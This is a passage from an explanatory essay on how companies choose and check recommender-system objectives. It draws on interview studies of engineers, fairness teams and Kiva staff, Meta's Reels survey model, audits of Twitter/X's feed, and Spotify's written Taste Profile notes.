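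The effect on listeners depends on the size of the boost. Suppose a listener has a 50% chance of finishing one song and a 48% chance of finishing another. A 5% boost raises the second song's score to 0.504 and puts it first, but she is almost as likely to finish it. A 50% boost could put a song with a 34% chance ahead of the one with a 50% chance, at 0.51. Spotify hasn't published the figure, so outsiders can't tell whether Discovery Mode mostly chooses between songs with nearly equal chances or replaces songs that listeners would clearly prefer.

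## Settling and defending the objective inside a company

An engineer can calculate how a 5% boost for promoted songs changes a ranking, but not whether to grant a sales team's request for a bigger boost. People with different jobs have to settle such questions together. Product managers decide what a product should do and which changes to build first. Data scientists design metrics and interpret tests, engineers build the models, and lawyers decide which data the company may use. At a news organisation, editors also help decide.

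Outsiders rarely see these people at work. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note that companies have published little about how they turn values into working systems. The researchers, several of whom work at Meta, Google, Spotify or the BBC, describe typical practice through an example that draws on their experience but doesn't record what any one company did.

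### From a vague aim to a number

In the example, a news service wants its readers to understand political views other than their own. By choosing this goal, the company assumes that readers currently see too little variety and that more would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence on both points mixed.

Staff who want a recommender to make readers more tolerant begin by looking into what could go wrong, since some people respond to opposing views by rejecting them. To get a number, they have human raters judge whether each of many sets of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. Engineers train a model on these judgements so that it can score any list the system might recommend. Each step is reasonable, but the score only predicts what raters would think of a list, so a list could score well without making any reader more tolerant.

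The team next considers how to raise the score. It could show articles from other viewpoints beneath each story or change the ranking. Changing the ranking takes more work, because variety is a property of the whole list. The team tries the new ranking on old data and then in an A/B test. If variety rises but people read less, the test results can't settle whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, so the team has to negotiate with colleagues who care about the other metrics. Stray and colleagues call this step "evaluate and advocate".

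Even after a team gets its objective adopted, later changes by other teams can erase the gains. To prevent this, companies set "guardrails", which limit how far a later change may lower the new measure. Suppose the ranking change raises the average variety score from 0.40 to 0.46, and the guardrail forbids any single change from lowering it by more than 2%. Five later changes that each use the full allowance would bring the score down to 0.46 × 0.98⁵, or about 0.416. Nearly three-quarters of the gain would be gone, even though every team had obeyed the rule. A fixed minimum of 0.45 would have blocked the second of those changes.

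User studies may test the idea at the start, but the company can't find out whether its readers have become more tolerant until after launch, when the score is already guiding the system. It can then use surveys and ethnographic research to find out.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) offers a comparison from outside recommendation, based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Passi and Barocas use "problem formulation" for the work of turning a goal into a question that data can answer, and describe it as uncertain and difficult. They argue that whether people judge a project fair often depends as much on the formulation as on the finished model. They also examine why teams choose one formulation even when another seems morally preferable.

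The same thing could easily happen at a music service. Suppose a manager asks engineers to help new artists, and the service has 1,000 places to give them. One engineer might fill the places with the new songs each listener is predicted to finish. Another might divide them equally among the artists. With 100 new artists, the first plan could give 900 places to the five who sound most like current hits, while the second would give each artist ten. The company could truthfully say that either plan helped new artists. A team in a hurry would probably choose the first, because the logs already record which songs people finish.

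### Who has the last word

Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, each serving over a billion customers a year. The 45- to 60-minute interviews took place in 2022 and focused on fairness, which included giving different groups of users equally good recommendations and stopping popular items from crowding out the rest.

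The 11 described similar routines. They first ask the legal and data teams for access to data, then spend more than half their time building and checking models, and finally test the result on real users. Every company had a fairness team, though not always by that name, but it typically joined only at the last stage. By then its advice could be out of date or hard to implement. One engineer said that if the fairness team wanted a feature removed, "normally we will simply do it", but that anything requiring a lot of work would probably need "another broader discussion".

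Lawyers had more influence than the fairness team. The lawyers joined at the start and gave definite answers, and the engineers liked working with them. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one engineer explained. Most of the engineers could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's advice.

All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. They had no agreed definition of it, so they wrote measures to suit each system, typically more than five new ones per project. About half had trouble reusing measures from earlier projects because their colleagues had left code but little explanation of its purpose.

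Smith (2025) found similar uncertainty at Spotify in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Colorado Boulder. The dissertation combines five studies of 102 people: 30 students who use recommenders, 13 content creators and dating-app users, 23 employees of the lending site Kiva, 15 Spotify staff and 21 experts on fairness. Only about half of them worked in industry.

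For the Spotify study, Smith, then an intern there, and two colleagues built a decision tree to help staff choose a fairness measure. They watched 15 engineers, data scientists, researchers and managers try to use it. One participant worried that recommendations might reinforce stereotypes about countries. That could harm the listeners who receive them or the artists from those countries, and each kind of harm needs a different measure.

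Another participant chose the measure closest to the company's existing business terms because it "would be easier to get PM [product manager] buy-in if needed". No manager had asked for this, but the participant anticipated what one would accept, which is one way a business goal can affect an objective without an order.

Participants generally thought that product managers should set the high-level aim and engineers should work out the details. One recalled that at a previous employer, whichever engineer was implementing the measure had in practice made the decision. Another described the process as "a lot of different decisions made by different people, together and separately".

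### When colleagues want different things

At Kiva, employees disagreed about what the recommender should aim for. Kiva is a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, such as $25, to borrowers around the world, and its recommender influences which borrowers lenders see. Smith and colleagues found that employees used "fair" in several ways. Some wanted to fund the loans that would do the most good, while others wanted to protect lenders from losses. Some emphasised equal opportunity for people whom banks neglect, and others discussed how far to respect lenders' own views about who deserves money.

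These ideas can lead to opposite rankings. Women have historically had less access to finance, which is a reason to promote their loans. But on Kiva, women are much more likely than men to get funded, which is a reason to promote men's loans. The choice depends on whether Kiva is trying to correct inequality in the world or on its own site, and an engineer can't settle that by measuring more carefully.

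One employee argued that doing good and avoiding risk needn't conflict, since a lender who gets her $25 back can lend it again. Suppose lenders always do this, and a loan is either repaid in full or lost:

| | Safer loans | Riskier loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment | 95% | 80% |
| Average number of loans over three rounds | 2.85 | 2.44 |
| Average number of loans with no time limit | 20 | 5 |

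Over three rounds, the riskier loans do more good overall if each does at least 17% more good than a safer one. With no time limit, each would have to do four times as much good as a safer one. Kiva could get the repayment rates from its records, but its staff would have to decide how far ahead to look and how to compare the good that two loans do.

News organisations have a similar problem with different measures. Vandenbroucke and Smets (2024), in *It's (Not) All About That CTR*, interviewed 11 professionals at two commercial news publishers. The interviewees cared about different stages in a reader's relationship with a publication, from reaching her to getting her to read, subscribe and stay. Journalistic, commercial and technical staff each had their own reasons for valuing some measures over others. Yet the publishers often judged their recommenders only by short-term figures such as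 click-through rate, the share of displayed articles that people click.

One likely reason is that clicks come in long before cancellations. *Balancing Needs and Values*, which reports on workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff in the Netherlands, also describes a tendency to favour work that serves immediate business goals. It attributes this to practical reasons, not to ill intent or an unwillingness to consider other values.

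The question of how staff use numbers is older than news recommenders. For the ethnography in *Data-Driven Editorial?*, a researcher observed and interviewed people at Gawker Media, *The New York Times* and Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement software. The study examined who interprets audience figures in general, and whether those figures affect only which stories an editor assigns and promotes, or also raises, promotions and layoffs. The difference matters for recommenders too. A reporter who distrusts clicks loses little by ignoring them if they affect only where her story appears, but if they affect her pay, she has a reason to write for clicks whatever the newsroom's official goal is.

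Managers may want data to inform journalists without controlling them. In *Actionable and reliable*, Tenor studied this hope in Sweden's major news organisations through focus groups and interviews with 19 senior managers. Tenor describes continuing tension between technological, business and editorial concerns, even as the organisations rely more on data.

Colleagues who agree on an objective may still disagree with their users. For *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners and 20 users of Chinese platforms that recommend local services such as restaurants and entertainment. They asked about recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. The practitioners had tried to protect privacy and earn trust, but users considered these efforts insufficient. The two groups also approached fairness from different starting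 points. Chen and colleagues trace such gaps partly to differences in power and in what each group wants from the system. A team could therefore meet its own privacy target and still leave users dissatisfied.

### How far small samples go

The interview studies cover different industries and countries, but they agree that decisions are spread across many people, that staff often lack a settled rule for choosing between aims, and that measures have an advantage if they are quick to calculate or already matter to the business. This agreement is good evidence that these things happen in a range of organisations, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

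All 11 of Yan and colleagues' interviewees spent at most 10% of their time on fairness. A random sample of 11 such engineers would have about a 5% chance of giving this result if the true share of engineers who spend that little time on fairness were about 76% (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through social media, direct emails and personal contacts, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

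The studies also aren't fully independent. Lex Beattie of Spotify co-wrote both the paper by Stray and colleagues and the Spotify study in Smith's dissertation, so one person's experience may inform both.

The study is also limited because Yan and colleagues spoke only to technical staff, who said the fairness teams came in late and were hard to understand. The fairness teams might have said that nobody invited them earlier.

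### Care and scale as separate axes

People who build recommenders also have to defend their objectives to outsiders, who often object that software can't care about music. In late 2015, Seaver tried The Yams, a Brooklyn company in high demand that promised playlists from people instead of algorithms. He listed some favourite artists and later received 20 songs with a note from "David", who wrote that the songs shared a feeling rather than a tempo or rhythm.

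Seaver joked about the delay online with Ben Fields, a computer scientist whose doctorate was on automatic playlists. "Who could guess that human intervention doesn't scale," Fields replied. The Yams saw the exchange and answered that they weren't trying to scale, and a few years later they had closed the service.

Fields had a point about the numbers. In 2021, Spotify had more than 356 million users. If each curator made 20 playlists a day for 250 days a year, Spotify would have needed about 71,000 curators to give each user one playlist a year.

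Brian Whitman of The Echo Nest accepted the need for scale but rejected the idea that it ruled out care. He was tired of what he called "man-versus-machine garbage", which put people like him on the machine's side. From about 2012, he showed audiences a diagram in which care and scale were separate axes instead of opposite ends of one line. He placed the main methods of recommendation on it and kept the best corner for his own company:

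| | Care | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Human editors | High | Low |
| Analysis of sound alone | Low | High |
| Collaborative filtering | Low | Low |
| The Echo Nest | High | High |

In a diagram, Whitman rated collaborative filtering, the industry's most popular method, low on scale because it has trouble with new and obscure songs. Seaver notes that the diagram resembles the charts founders use to position their companies when looking for investors.

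The relationship between care and scale in Whitman's diagram depends heavily on his placements. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, human editors and sound analysis alone give a correlation of −1 between care and scale. Adding collaborative filtering changes it to −0.5, and adding The Echo Nest, Whitman's own company, brings it to 0. Care and scale are therefore independent in this diagram only if one accepts his placement of The Echo Nest.

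Seaver calls this way of thinking "decorrelation". He first encountered it in a 2011 talk by David Huron, a researcher on the psychology of music, who told an audience of music engineers that technology could remove conflicts between values. Huron's example was contraception, which lets people have sex without having children. In vector terms, contraception turned two arrows that had pointed the same way until they were almost at right angles, so that people could move along one without the other. Huron's ideal was a world in which all values were at right angles. Whitman didn't remember the talk, but he described his own diagram in similar terms, as if he had carried out a statistical analysis in his head, although neither he nor Huron had data to support his arrows.

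The idea is still useful in practice, because careful work can reach millions of people if it goes into something they all share. When a curator at The Yams improved a playlist, one listener benefited, but when Ellie's quality assurance team at Whisper corrected an artist's data, the correction could improve recommendations throughout the company's services.

It can also leave people out. Whitman cared mainly for data. He argued that this would produce a system useful to musicians, but the staff who dealt with musicians worked elsewhere in the company. He spoke of "care people" and "scale people", and Seaver warns that if companies give the two jobs to separate teams, the care teams often lack resources and usually lose when their goals conflict with growth. A company that treats care and scale as independent can pursue both, but it can also tell the care team that growth is not its concern.

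### Gardeners, park rangers and responsibility

Ellie called herself a "data gardener". She spent her days weeding out errors that kept appearing in Whisper's software, and she found the work meditative. Tim Quirk compared his staff at Google Music to park rangers. Both metaphors describe people looking after something they didn't wholly make.

Seaver sees an admission of limited control where critics see an attempt to disown choices. Engineers can admit that limit without denying responsibility. When they change a ranking, they can't fully control the result, because users respond and the model then learns from their responses. The Chinese video platform that promoted bedtime reminders presumably didn't foresee that late-night viewing would rise, but it was still responsible for watching what happened and changing course.

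Seaver and the critics may both be right, since a metaphor can be sincere and still mislead the people who hear it. A metaphor is easier to judge by how someone uses it. Ellie's gardening metaphor gave her a reason to keep checking the data, but a manager could use the same metaphor to excuse a foreseeable failure by claiming that nobody could have prevented it.

Staff sometimes reject a metaphor for this reason. Some people at Kiva had described the site as a marketplace where some loans get funded and others don't, and "it's not our fault". An employee told Smith's colleagues that this was "completely not true". Kiva had made the algorithm and many of the rules that determined which loans people saw, so "we are responsible for who gets funded and who doesn't".

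### Do owners and markets decide anyway?

Engineers usually work for the company that owns the recommender system, and both Billesbach and Huang wanted Seaver's book to say more about economic pressure or power inside companies. In *Tailors of taste*, Billesbach also asks for a connection to the longer and often racist history of turning people into data, which Colin Koopman traces in *How We Became Our Data* (2019). That history would help readers judge a company's claim that its algorithms are new and largely free of human bias.

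If owners and markets decide the objective, an engineer's beliefs may make little difference. Suppose a company's investors require rapid growth, and its chief engineer refuses to optimise for time spent. The company could replace her with someone who will, and a study of either engineer's ideas about taste would not explain why the company chose that objective.

In work on care and scale, Seaver explains that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to do badly and rely on rare, dramatic successes to pay for the rest, so they push every company to grow fast. Some investors have also adopted the language of care. Reid Hoffman and Paul Graham advise founders to do things that don't scale, such as helping early users one by one, because this helps a company grow later. Individual attention to users, which The Yams offered as an alternative to scale, can therefore also help a company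 achieve it.

Economic pressure also leaves many choices undecided. Investors who want growth don't specify whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 20, or whether a variety score should come from raters or from clicks. Researchers have to look inside companies to see how the pressure affects these choices. Sometimes it works through an explicit target, such as YouTube's billion hours a day. At Spotify it worked through one person's guess about what a product manager would approve. In the interviews by Yan and colleagues, it worked through the time engineers felt able to spend on fairness. One of those engineers said that, from the organisation's perspective, "improving 'important' metrics brings more impact".

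Interviews and fieldwork inside commercial companies can't show how different the objectives would be under other owners, but nonprofits and public broadcasters provide some evidence. Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate each story for its importance, public service value and lifespan, according to Stray and colleagues, and its recommender can use those ratings. A commercial service could collect the same ratings but has less reason to pay for them. Kiva has no shareholders to satisfy, yet its staff also worried that pushing lenders towards needier borrowers would drive them away and leave less money to lend. Some of the pressure to keep users happy therefore comes from depending on them, whether or not the service seeks a profit. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need to compare commercial and public services with similar technology and audiences.

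### Do reflective builders choose better objectives?

None of these studies measured whether teams that think harder about their values produce recommenders that serve people better. They do show how reflection can help and what its limits are. One of Yan and colleagues' interviewees said their view of fairness had been greatly shaped by reading about COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts that reporters accused of bias against Black defendants. The same engineer wanted more time to work on fairness but thought that giving it only a small share made sense from the organisation's perspective.

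Reflection can also produce misplaced confidence. In the Spotify study, four participants said that choosing between individual and group fairness was one of the easiest decisions in the tree, but all four had picked the option that seemed to fit their problem less well. One wanted to know whether artists from different countries were stereotyped, which is a question about groups, but chose to measure fairness between individuals. A colleague who knew the terms could have corrected this quickly, while thinking longer about the ethics might not have helped.

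Conscientious people also tend to look for the problems they already suspect. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed based their early fairness measures on intuition and experience, and often discovered other biases only after real users tried the system. The developers Seaver studied had a similar blind spot when they concluded that they just liked music more than their listeners did.

Reflection seems more likely to change an objective when it comes early and someone has the authority to act on it. In the companies that Yan and colleagues studied, lawyers were involved early and had that authority, and several interviewees wanted the fairness team to join sooner and give equally clear guidance. But lawyers can be clear partly because legislators have already argued about the rules. A fairness team that issued a simple rule for thousands of user groups might get faster compliance but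 a worse objective.

Companies can also involve the people a recommender affects. Stray and colleagues cite a project that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, in which representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking function. This would be harder for a company with a billion customers, because its staff would first have to decide which customers to ask.

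## Checking the objective against what people say they want

A company can survey a random sample of its customers and compare their answers with its ranking scores. Suppose a video service asks 1,000 people whether the video they just watched was worth seeing. If they say yes to 70% of the highest-scoring videos and 40% of the lowest-scoring ones, the score still tracks something they value. If the figures are 55% and 54%, the score may predict what people watch, but not whether they will think it was worth seeing.

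Non-engagement signals are evidence about an item that doesn't come from clicks, likes or viewing time. They include survey answers, controls such as a "see less" button, and quality scores, such as a rating of how much a headline resembles clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop on these signals whose 18 participants included representatives of seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. Some of the findings come from public or leaked documents, and others only from what unnamed platforms told the workshop.

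### Asking a random few

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey on Facebook's short-video feed. During randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the company collects thousands of answers a day.

Random selection gives surveys an advantage over likes and controls. Surveys reach people who never use either, whereas a small share of users often produces most of the likes. People can also use likes and controls strategically, for instance by reporting posts they want others not to see.

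People can ignore a survey question, which can skew the result if some groups answer more often than others. Suppose a service asks 5,000 daily users and 5,000 occasional users whether a video matched their interests. Of the daily users, 500 answer and 70% of them say yes. Only 100 occasional users answer, and 40% of them say yes. The raw result is 390 out of 600, or 65%. If the two groups matter equally, the team should give each occasional user's answer five times the weight, which lowers the result to 55%.

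Meta weights survey responses to correct for uneven sampling and non-response. This works only if the people who answer resemble the others in their group. For example, occasional users who are annoyed with the feed may be more likely than other occasional users to swipe away the question along with the video, and weighting by frequency of use can't correct for their missing answers.

POPROX, a research platform that emails people personalised news, has had serious trouble getting subscribers to answer its surveys. It needs the surveys because many subscribers read the headlines in the email and never click, so the team can't tell from the log whether they are satisfied. Higley and colleagues kept the weekly survey short by rotating its topics over five weeks and measuring each with a single question. They still report "very low engagement" from their unpaid subscribers, and are considering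 incentives. Incentives would probably bring in more answers, but might also attract a different set of people.

### How the wording changes the answer

Workshop participants found significant differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so a mildly useful post and one that made a big difference to someone's week may get the same answer. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

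Platforms also choose survey questions based on the answers they produce. Several told the workshop that they had experimented with wording until the answers correlated with quality measures they already had. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision.

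Teams can also use retention to choose which survey question to ask. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers were better than engagement signals or other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day. This is a good reason to use the question to forecast retention, but a poor reason to use it to check whether retention is the right aim, because the team would be choosing the question whose answers best match retention. A post that someone regretted reading could still score well if she expected to come back for more like it.

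### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

A feed contains far more posts than surveys can cover, so engineers train models to predict how people would have answered about the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which YouTube engineers predicted survey responses with a neural network and used the predictions in ranking. Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube executive who had overseen the move to watch time, wrote in 2021 that the company predicted "potential survey responses for everyone". Meta does the same with "worth your time" surveys on Facebook.

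These predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for only 4% of the variation (0.2²). They can still improve a feed of hundreds of posts, even though the model will often be wrong about a particular post. If both predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will have an average answer about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than the answers for roughly 64% of all posts.

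For Reels, Meta added a small model that predicts the survey answer from the main model's predictions of likes, viewing time and other actions, together with some new features. Such a model could learn that a long watch followed by a like is better evidence of interest than a long watch alone. Meta first reduced the five-point answers to yes or no, which removes some noise but treats a lukewarm yes like an enthusiastic one.

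Meta compared the new model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. Its published accuracy figures imply that about 393 of every 1,000 surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests, and that the two methods would sort those 1,000 videos as follows:

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Picks that really matched | 178 | 260 |
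| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |

More than half of the old rules' picks were wrong. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules, but it would never have found a good video.

Meta now includes the prediction as a term in the Reels ranking formula, giving a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demoting those with a low one. It also uses the prediction earlier, to find candidate videos. In A/B tests with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but doesn't give a figure.

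The better ratings are expected, since engineers had trained the system to produce them. Once predicted answers to a question are part of the score, further answers to that question can't independently check it. An independent check requires a different question, or an outcome that engineers didn't train the system to improve. Retention partly serves that purpose here. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by item surveys helped retention. Meta's result is therefore useful, although the company chose what to publish.

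### Why overall satisfaction hardly moves

People's opinion of a whole service is much harder to change than their opinion of the next video. When Facebook tested its "meaningful social interactions" ranking in 2018 against a group that kept the old version, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. An internal document from 2020 described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

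Part of the reason is that, as with retention, tests need very large groups to detect small changes. Large changes to ranking have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a change of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers per group, and detecting 0.01 takes 157,000. If 2% of people answer, the team would have to survey nearly eight million people per group to get 157,000 answers.

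A test that finds no change may therefore have been too small. It may also have missed effects that reach both groups. If publishers respond to a new formula by writing angrier posts, people whose feeds still use the old formula will see some of those posts too.

The effect of a ranking change can also reverse over time. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users, removing some quality terms from their ranking. Their activity was higher by most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but lower after two years. Platforms typically test a feature for one or two weeks before launching it. A team that relied on viewing time over that period would probably have rejected YouTube's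 change and approved Facebook's.

### Twitter's feed and the tweets people wanted

Outside researchers have compared a live feed with what its users said they wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the company published its formula. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed.

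Each participant then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether the tweet was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), based on how much the ratings varied among the chronological tweets:

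| | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of her own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 SD |

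Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm, so by that measure it was a clear success. But users wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than tweets from the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be more wanted than about 52% of chronological tweets, and its average political tweet would be more wanted than about 43% of chronological political tweets. Its average tweet would also be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets.

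Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty tweets. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by people on the other side. The feeds had fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side, but about as many attacking the other side.

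Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, avoided most of this problem but added a goal that the researchers, not the users, had chosen. With only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from, though a platform could search a much larger pool.

The participants were crowd-workers willing to install an extension, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' content and got similar results, so readers' biases probably don't explain the extra anger. They couldn't use GPT-4 to check which tweets people wanted.

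### What changed when people switched feeds

The audit recorded reactions to single tweets at one moment. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) followed American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the study. They asked participants about their political attitudes and use of X, but not whether they wanted the posts they saw.

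The effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people started on. When people on the chronological feed were moved to the algorithm, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. The views of those who switched on policy and current events also became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their politics. Neither switch measurably changed party loyalty, hostility between parties or well-being.

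Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. A chronological feed is therefore still partly shaped by the algorithm's earlier choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem may have made Twitter's two feeds look more alike in their comparison than they would have if no algorithm had ever influenced whom people followed.

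The studies' findings on polarisation also seem to conflict. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm selected, yet using the algorithm for seven weeks didn't measurably increase hostility between parties. Both findings can be true if the reaction to a single tweet fades, or if attitudes towards parties are too settled to change in seven weeks.

A third study suggests how a feed could conflict with what its users say they value. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. They compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values a language model detected in the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts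 they followed. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted from those posts was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. If someone argues with a post and her reply leads the system to show her similar posts, she will have more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their labelled engagement data came from only 149 people.

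### Aspirations in surveys, impulses in logs

When surveys and feeds disagree, the surveys may be wrong. Economists have usually trusted choices more, because what people say may not predict what they do, and because respondents may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Answers can also reflect aspiration, as when a viewer says she loves documentaries but watches comedies every night.

Behaviour can also misrepresent what people want, because they may look at something without wanting more of it. Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, compares what engagement can promote to a "car crash we can't look away from", as quoted by Social Media Today. Pinterest uses non-engagement signals to avoid mistaking attention for preference.

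More data on behaviour won't settle which account is right. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong (one of their co-authors) and Sören Mindermann that an observer can't work out from someone's actions alone both what she prefers and how rationally she pursues it. A woman who replies to infuriating posts every evening may want calm and be bad at getting it, or want arguments and be good at finding them. The observer has to assume something about her before concluding which is true.

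Asking a user what she wants would help, but her considered answer isn't necessarily truer. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their real preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Asking people also doesn't reliably make a feed broader. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier Facebook study that defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to posts from their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it.

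Platforms can use both kinds of evidence, as Meta does, but they then have to decide how much weight to give a predicted survey answer relative to a predicted like. That weight might reasonably vary by subject. The case for relying more on surveys is stronger for political posts, where Twitter's users wanted the algorithm's choices less, than for cooking videos.

### Telling the recommender in writing

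A survey can only ask about what the service has already shown, while a written request lets a person ask for something new or object to the service's mistaken idea of her taste. Spotify had reason to offer this option because its systems had treated everything a listener streamed as "representative" of her taste, as its engineers acknowledged in *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023). Parents who played the theme song of the children's programme *Bluey* on repeat found it among their top songs of the year.

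Spotify first let listeners exclude playlists, and later individual tracks, from the profile it uses for recommendations. According to Spotify, excluding a track reduces the effect of its past and future plays. In March 2026 Spotify announced Taste Profile, which shows people a summary of their listening and lets them correct it in their own words. The feature started with Premium subscribers in New Zealand and reached those aged 18 and over in the United States on 23 September.

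Listeners can write notes telling Spotify what they want to hear, for example that they are training for a marathon and want upbeat songs in the morning, or that they are tired of a passing obsession. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) reports that changes to the home page typically appear within a few hours, and that listeners can edit or delete their notes. The notes only guide the system, and Spotify says it can't enforce rules such as "always show" or "never show".

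A person who writes "less sad music" leaves most of the decisions to Spotify. Its engineers, or a model they have trained, must decide which songs are sad, how many to remove, and whether to keep a sad song she plays every day. Spotify says her input helps determine what the home page prioritises. It doesn't say how much weight it gives her request relative to her listening history, or whether it judges the feature by how well the page follows her request or by how long she then listens.

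POPROX subscribers rate topics instead of writing sentences, but the system still has to turn "very interested in science" into an order of articles. Higley and colleagues on the POPROX team give the model a short definition of each topic as if it were a headline. The model converts the definition into a vector, compares it with the vectors of the day's articles, and produces one score for interest and another for disinterest. The system then subtracts the disinterest score from the interest score.

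Suppose a subscriber likes politics and dislikes sport. An article about public money for a stadium might score 0.7 for interest and 0.4 for disinterest. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3. An election story with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 would get 0.5 and rank higher. The team trained the model only on other people's clicks on another news service. When a subscriber declares an interest in science, the model treats that declaration much as though she had clicked on a headline that defined science.

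Other platforms mostly offer simpler controls, such as Facebook's options to show more or fewer posts like a given one. Spotify also accepts typed and spoken requests, which suit a passing mood better than a lasting taste.

Few people use such controls. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that only a single-digit percentage of active users used controls other than following accounts. Default settings strongly affect use. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through methods such as prompts and more visible buttons.

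Cunningham and colleagues report some hope that AI assistants would encourage people to say what they want, along with doubts that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Taste Profile tests that idea, but Hypebot's report includes no figures on how many people write notes or how much their recommendations change.

Some evidence suggests that even rarely used controls can help. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of posts to train a model that predicted dislike. When it added the predictions to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Most people never press the X, but the model can use clicks from those who do to predict what others will dislike. Spotify could test whether written notes also help by delaying action on a random half of them for a week, then asking the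 writers in both groups whether their home page had become more like what they requested.

### When recommendations change what people want

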